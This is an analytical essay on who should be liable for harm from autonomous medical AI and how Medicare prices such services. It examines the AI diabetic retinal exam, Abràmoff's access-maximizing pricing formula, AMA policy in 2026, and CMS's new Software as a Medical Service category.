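Xu (2026), in *From "assistant" to "autonomous"*, describes a hypothetical case of this sort, in which a chatbot rates a patient's suicide risk as low and the patient later dies by suicide. Clinicians officially review the chatbot's ratings, but the clinic assigns a review only when the rating exceeds a set threshold, and clinicians have accepted 99% of the low-risk ratings over the past year. Xu argues that the developer's liability should increase as meaningful human review decreases, whatever the product's official classification, and treats this chatbot as close to fully autonomous.

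The principle is sound, but a high approval rate is poor evidence by itself. If software is right 99% of the time, a careful reviewer will approve about 99% of its results. It would be more informative to know how long clinicians spend on each result, whether they catch errors inserted as a test, and whether they could do the task without the software. Xu's proposal does weigh several factors, not only the approval rate.

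Appendix S cannot resolve such cases, because it assigns no liability. A court would need evidence of what the clinician actually did.

### Where the law stands

US courts have decided few cases on harm from medical AI. Stanford HAI's *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* (2024) summarizes a search of 803 court cases that found 51 relevant decisions on physical injuries from AI and other software, some of them outside healthcare. At least up to early 2024, the law made it hard for patients to win claims against developers, the party Abràmoff thinks should pay. Courts have hesitated to apply product liability to software because it is not a tangible object. Most states require the patient to show that a safer design was possible and that the injury was foreseeable, which is difficult when nobody outside the company can inspect the model. Federal law also blocks injury claims in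 state courts for certain devices that the FDA has cleared.

A developer may also rely on the "learned intermediary" doctrine, which requires a manufacturer to warn the physician, not the patient, about a product's risks because the physician can supposedly judge them. Xu argues that the rule makes little sense for generative AI, whose mistakes can be almost impossible for a busy physician to detect. The same objection applies when AI performs a retinal exam in the office of a family doctor who cannot read the photographs. The rule is still in force. In *Himes v. Somatics* (2024), a case about a medical device without AI, the California Supreme Court reaffirmed it but made it easier for patients to prove that a missing warning caused their injury.

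Scholars writing in 2025 and 2026 mostly agree with Abràmoff about which way liability should shift, but treat the law as unsettled. The 2025 review *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging* repeats his division of liability between developers of autonomous tools and users of assistive ones, but says there is no definitive answer yet and favors distributing liability more widely. Iong would keep the treating physician primarily responsible when AI is assistive. As the AI becomes more autonomous, Iong would place more liability on the organizations behind it, which can include the hospital as well as the creator.

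### The AMA's policy of June 2026

In June 2026 the AMA's House of Delegates, which sets the association's policy, adopted new principles on AI. According to the AMA's announcement, AI should serve as "an assistive tool—not an autonomous decision-maker". A month earlier, the AMA's CPT Editorial Panel had revised Appendix S and kept the autonomous class.

The two decisions conflict less than they appear to. The Panel can describe software that makes medical decisions without believing that software *should* make them. The resolution, as quoted in *AMA Adopts Policy Pushing Back on AI Creep in Medicine* (2026), calls for AI to "be used at the direction of the treating physician", which arguably covers an exam that a doctor prescribes. It also directs the AMA to study how autonomous AI might be regulated and licensed, which suggests that the delegates had not ruled it out completely.

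Still, the principle in the announcement, taken literally, excludes the retinal exam. Another AMA policy in Tyroch's reprint also excludes it, unless the exam counts as an exception. Under that policy, a qualified human should be in the loop "with few exceptions", and this person is defined as a physician who could provide the same service without AI. Few family doctors could do the retinal exam without AI. There is also disagreement about whether such a rule makes patients safer. Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) reports that John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, insists physicians "have to be in the loop", and contrasts his view with an opinion piece in the journal JAMA, which argued that keeping them there may lead to worse outcomes.

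The June policy also undermines the AMA's position on liability. If a physician must direct every AI tool and make every decision, all medical AI is assistive by Abràmoff's test. Under his rule, the physician is then liable for its mistakes, an outcome the AMA has opposed since 2019.

On October 29, 2026, the AMA published a framework on liability for clinical AI. According to *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026), the framework divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems and targets indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts. Shared responsibility is easier to reconcile with the June policy, because a physician can oversee a tool without being liable for flaws that no reasonable oversight would have revealed. But it is less simple than Abràmoff's rule, under which who made the decision determines who pays.

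## The argument that autonomous AI should be paid for as a service

No physician reads the photographs in an autonomous retinal exam, so a payment system built around physicians' work has nothing obvious to pay for. Abràmoff argues that payers should treat the computer's decision as a service with its own value, which he calls "AI work". He also argues that clinics won't adopt autonomous AI unless someone pays them to use it, and that at some price every patient could have the exam without any increase in total spending.

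Assistive AI is easier for payers to handle. A radiologist who uses detection software still bills for reading the scan, so a payer can treat the software as one of the radiologist's tools. An autonomous exam has no reading fee to cover the cost of the software.

### Fitting AI into the fee schedule

Medicare's physician fee schedule assigns each service relative value units for physician work, malpractice insurance and practice expense (staff, equipment, supplies and overhead). A conversion factor turns the units into dollars, with an adjustment for local costs, according to CMS's *Calendar Year (CY) 2027 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Proposed Rule* (2026). The factor for most clinicians in 2026 is $33.40, so a service with two units pays $66.80 before the adjustment.

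An autonomous exam has no physician work, but it does have practice expense. Abràmoff and colleagues propose counting the charge for the AI as a direct practice expense, which CMS can price from the invoices of companies that sell the service. This approach is attractive because it needs no new law or payment system. Oddly, it also means that Medicare pays for "AI work" as an expense, as it does for a camera, rather than as work.

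The proposal also depends on competition to keep invoices reasonable. The paper assumes "a competitive marketplace", but a company that has the only authorized product, as IDx did in 2018, can largely set its own price.

### Five ways to set a price

The paper compares five starting points for the price of an AI service.

| Basis | What the price reflects | Abràmoff and colleagues' assessment |
|---|---|---|
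| Cost-effective value | The extra costs that arise without the service, such as treating a disease found late | Unlikely to save money, and dependent on assumptions about how people value their health |
| Substitution value | What payers now pay a human for the service | Unlikely to save money |
| Access-maximizing value | Current spending on the service, spread over everyone who needs it | Lowers the price per patient and encourages access |
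| Marginal cost | The cost of examining one more patient once the AI exists | Too low to sustain AI creators |
| Total cost of ownership | Development, testing and running costs together | Affordable only to the wealthiest health systems |

They prefer the access-maximizing value, partly because they find a fault in each of the others. But they reject the total cost of ownership too quickly. A large upfront payment would exclude poorer clinics, but a company can recover the same total through a small fee for each exam.

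### The formula

Suppose *n* patients need an exam, a share *c* of them get it, and each exam costs the payer v_c. The payer now spends v_c × n × c. If AI examined all *n* patients at a price of v_e each, the payer would spend v_e × n. Setting the two amounts equal, *n* cancels out:

v_e = v_c × c

Abràmoff's company set v_c at $175, the median Medicare payment for an eye exam by an eye care provider in 2015, and *c* at 0.3, an estimate of the share of Medicare patients with diabetes who had the exam. Averaged over all these patients, including those who had no exam, the cost is $52.50 each, which the paper gives as about $55.

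The company then designed the product to fit that price. A more expensive camera would have made the algorithms cheaper to develop but would have pushed the cost of each exam above the target. The company chose a cheaper camera and spent more on the algorithms, because it pays for their development only once however many patients use them.

The price changes a good deal with *c*, if v_c stays at $175:

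| Share who now get the exam (*c*) | Price per patient (v_e) | Patients per 1,000 who now miss out |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | $26.25 | 850 |
| 0.30 | $52.50 | 700 |
| 0.50 | $87.50 | 500 |
| 0.80 | $140.00 | 200 |
| 1.00 | $175.00 | 0 |

The method is meant to improve access, but it sets the lowest price for services that most patients miss and the full human rate for those that everyone already receives. Total revenue at full access would equal what payers spend today, so a company choosing its next product would earn more from a well-attended exam than from a neglected one with the same human price and the same number of patients in need.

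Abràmoff could reply that examining one more patient costs an AI creator little, so even a low price can be profitable at high volume. That is plausible for the AI's decision, but a clinic still needs a camera and a person to operate it, and patients' past missed exams don't lower those costs.

### Two assumptions and a missing cost

One of the paper's two stated assumptions is that payers would be willing to spend as much in total if everyone had the exam as they spend now. This looks safe, and may understate what they would pay. Medicare agreed to pay about $175 for each exam, and it spent only $52,500 per 1,000 patients because most of them didn't come. If they had all gone to a specialist, Medicare would have owed $175,000, which is why the paper calls its figure a lower bound.

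The other assumption, that AI can examine the whole population at risk, is weaker. The software cannot read every picture, its label excludes patients already diagnosed with retinopathy, and some people with diabetes rarely see a doctor. If AI examined only 600 of the 1,000 patients, the payer could spend the same total at $87.50 per exam. At $52.50, the payer would save money and the creator would earn less than the formula predicted.

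A larger problem is that the formula leaves out the cost of care after a positive result. The paper excludes this care on the ground that other payment methods deal with it. But every patient with a positive result also needs a specialist's exam. If one in five of the 1,000 patients tested positive and each specialist exam cost $175, the referrals would add $35,000, for a total of $87,500. In the 2018 trial, which included extra high-risk patients, the share was 29%. The money would be well spent if it saved people's sight, but the price caps spending only on the first exam, not on diagnosing the disease.

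The formula's result also depends on the choice of $175. A specialist's exam can reveal glaucoma, cataracts and much else, while the software checks for one condition. A closer human equivalent is a physician reading the same photographs remotely, which has its own CPT code. If that reading cost a hypothetical $60, the formula would give $18.

Two of the paper's seven authors, Abràmoff and Juli Goldstein, have conflicts of interest as AI creators. According to the paper, the other five have no interest in any AI that receives payment, but the affiliations include the AI Healthcare Coalition, which the paper gives as an example of the AI creators who support the framework. The paper does include the formula and its inputs, so a skeptical payer can replace $175 with another number. The conflicts of interest are a reason to check those inputs, particularly the comparison with a full specialist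 exam, which favors the company most.

### Paying for liability

Abràmoff and colleagues define the cost of an AI system as what its creator charges to recover its investment and running expenses, and they include "liability protection" among those expenses. This connects the argument about payment with the one about liability, because a creator that is liable for the software's mistakes has to buy insurance, and the price of the exam has to cover the premiums.

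A payer that accepts the whole argument is buying both a diagnosis and a promise to compensate patients for errors. The payer could reasonably ask to see the terms of that promise, because a company that caps its liability by contract would be charging for protection it only partly provides.

### What Medicare pays for the retinal exam

Code 92229 was created in May 2019, and clinics could bill it from January 2021. For the first year Medicare had no national price for the exam, and the regional contractors that process its claims set their own prices. In November 2021 CMS finalized national values, which Abràmoff and colleagues give as $45 to $64 per exam from January 1, 2022, depending on location and other factors.

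The middle of that range is about $55. *Diagnosing Diabetic Retinopathy With Artificial Intelligence* (Abramoff, Mortensen and Tava, 2021) describes payment "at the $55 level" as a milestone that required all parties to understand the value of autonomous AI work. CMS set its price without the formula. In its fee schedule rule for 2022, it borrowed the practice expense value of an existing code for modifying a contact lens, another eye service with no physician work. CMS acknowledged that the two services were different but judged that they used similar resources. The exam got a national price, as Abràmoff wanted, but CMS did not put a value on the computer's decision.

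It is also unclear how much of the money is left for the clinic. According to the paper, the company settled on a charge of $55 per patient, and the wording suggests that this also covers taking the pictures and managing the results. If the company charged $55 for the software alone, a clinic in an area where Medicare pays $45 would lose $10 on each Medicare patient before paying the camera operator.

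Clinics have other financial reasons to offer the exam. The National Committee for Quality Assurance, which writes widely used measures of insurers' performance, counts the autonomous exam towards its measure for diabetic eye exams. A Medicare program that adjusts clinicians' pay for quality also counts it. For a clinic or an insurer close to a target, the bonus for reaching it might be worth more than the fee.

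The conversion factor for most clinicians will fall 2.3%, from $33.40 in 2026 to $32.63 in 2027, according to Kent's *The 2027 physician fee schedule final rule*. Payment for the exam in a doctor's office will fall by the same percentage unless the exam's units change, which they could, because CMS is revising how it calculates practice expense. In July 2026 CMS proposed phasing out a step that keeps each specialty's total in line with survey data from 2007 or earlier, and in November it announced that the final rule removes outdated steps from the formula. Data that old can't reflect what clinics spend on AI, so the reform matters to any service whose payment mostly covers practice expense.

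### Temporary payments for assistive tools

Around the time the retinal exam received a permanent national price, CMS was paying for two assistive products in a much more limited way, through add-on payments to hospitals under a program for new technology. The two that qualified were Viz LVO, the stroke-detection software, and Caption Guidance, which helps staff take heart ultrasounds.

Medicare normally pays a hospital one fixed amount for an inpatient stay. Medicare's add-on payment for new technology applies only if the stay costs the hospital more than that amount, covers at most 65% of the technology's cost, and ends after three years. The product must also be new, costly and a substantial clinical improvement. An FDA "breakthrough" designation could satisfy the newness and improvement tests, but CMS has since ended that option in its inpatient rule for fiscal 2027 (California Hospital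 Association, 2026).

The contrast fits Abràmoff's view that a decision by a computer is a service and a tool for a clinician is an expense. But the two kinds of product also differ in where hospitals and clinics use them. A fixed payment for a hospital stay covers nearly all the care given during it, whether by a person or a machine, so an autonomous test on an inpatient would also be hard to bill separately.

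### Whether payment brings access

The argument for the access-maximizing value depends on AI reaching people who now miss the exam. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, including Abràmoff, 2024) provides the best evidence that AI can do this. It reports the ACCESS trial, which randomized 164 people aged 8 to 21 with diabetes. One group was offered the AI exam during a diabetes appointment, and the other was referred to an eye doctor and given some education about why the exam matters. Within six months, everyone in the AI group had completed an exam, compared with 22% of the other group. Of the patients with an abnormal AI result, 64% then saw an eye doctor.

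That difference is very large because patients who are already in the building don't have to make another appointment. However, all the participants were attending a diabetes clinic and had agreed to join a study. The trial is strong evidence that patients complete an exam offered on the spot, but it did not test whether a fee of about $55 persuades clinics to buy the camera and train the staff.

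Early insurance claims suggest that the fee did not lead to wide use of the AI retinal exam. In *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims*, Wu and colleagues (2023) found about 15,000 claims for the exam in a large national database covering January 2018 to June 2023. It was one of the two most used AI services with a CPT code, but 15,000 claims is a small number in a country where tens of millions of people have diabetes. The figure is hard to reconcile with the "rapid and increasingly widespread implementation" that Abramoff and colleagues described in 2021. The national price was only 18 months old when the data ended, so the claims are weak evidence of its long-run effect. Still, they make it doubtful that a billing code and a price are enough by themselves to bring the exam into wide use.

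### Software as a Medical Service

Medicare pays hospital outpatient departments through a separate system, which sorts services into groups and pays one rate for each group. In July 2026 CMS proposed a category in that system called "Software as a Medical Service" (SaMS), for software that supports clinical decisions through algorithmic analysis. The name replaces "Software as a Service", which already means ordinary cloud software.

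According to Discoveries in Health Policy's *The 2027 OPPS Proposed Rule* (2026), the proposal listed 36 billing codes as SaMS. CMS would move 21 of them, which hospitals could already bill separately, into groups for new technology at roughly their 2026 rates. A new "O1" label would mark SaMS that Medicare pays for separately. Some other software would stay "conditionally packaged", meaning Medicare often includes it in the payment for another service. CMS called the plan interim because it had not settled how to value algorithms, which hospitals may pay for by subscription, license or use.

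The proposal would also move software analyses of laboratory results from the laboratory fee schedule to the new technology groups, according to Reed Smith's *CMS proposes an interim payment policy for software as a medical service*. McDermott+'s *CY 2027 Physician Fee Schedule (PFS) proposed rule takeaways* notes that the physician fee schedule proposal included a matching change for services that consist only of an algorithm.

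CMS finalized the outpatient rule on November 3, 2026. *CMS’ final 2027 outpatient pay rule brings hospitals little relief on 340B* (Muoio, 2026) describes the rule's main disputed policies, which concern hospital payment in general, as moderated but largely intact. *DEA telemedicine rule settles prescribing flap* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that Medicare recognized SaMS for payment in November, but that officials are still working out what some AI services are worth and asking the industry for advice.

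CMS's new category includes software from all three classes in Appendix S. The July list includes software that assesses heart risk from an electrocardiogram, software that estimates fractional flow reserve from a CT scan, and automated analysis of retinal images. These match the Panel's examples of assistive, augmentative and autonomous AI. The category's definition depends on whether software analyzes data for a clinical purpose, not on who makes the decision. The phrase "supports clinical decisions" describes the retinal exam rather poorly.

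This weakens Abràmoff's link between autonomy and payment. Software can be paid for separately even when a physician makes every decision, so AI doesn't have to be autonomous to count as a service. His reasoning may still matter for the amount. If a physician also bills for interpreting the output, a payer has grounds to pay less for the software than for an autonomous exam that takes the physician's place. Neither the new label nor the interim rates reflect that difference.

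Appendix S still influences payment indirectly, through the wording of new CPT codes, but this influence may shrink. The Endocrine Society's *CY 2027 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Proposed Rule Summary* points to signs that CMS might move away from the AMA's processes for writing and valuing codes, since the agency has proposed several of its own codes to replace CPT codes.

### The risk of overuse

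Any payment per exam gives clinics and companies a reason to do more exams. Discoveries in Health Policy reports that CMS raised the concern that "per-click" software fees can encourage more use of the software. The risk is greater with software than with physicians, because software isn't limited by working hours as a specialist is.

There is a fairly good reply, for the retinal exam, to the concern that paying for each use encourages overuse. Most patients have too few exams, guidelines recommend them regularly, a physician has to prescribe the test, and an insurer can refuse to pay for a second exam in the same year. Waste is more likely to come from duplication, when a clinic tests someone who already sees an eye specialist. The reply is much weaker for software that can run on every scan in a hospital's archive, where no guideline defines how much use is enough.

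CMS's November 2026 roadmap for clinical AI also proposes paying for results in prevention, screening and the management of chronic disease, according to Bettelheim and Owens. CMS could do this through Medicare's ACCESS model, a payment program for chronic care that is unrelated to the trial of the same name. Paying for results would reduce the incentive to run needless tests, but it only partly suits a retinal exam, because the outcome that matters is whether the patient still has their sight years later. A more practical version would hold back part of the fee until a patient with a positive result has seen a specialist, though the AI creator's full payment would then depend on the clinic making the appointment and the patient keeping it.
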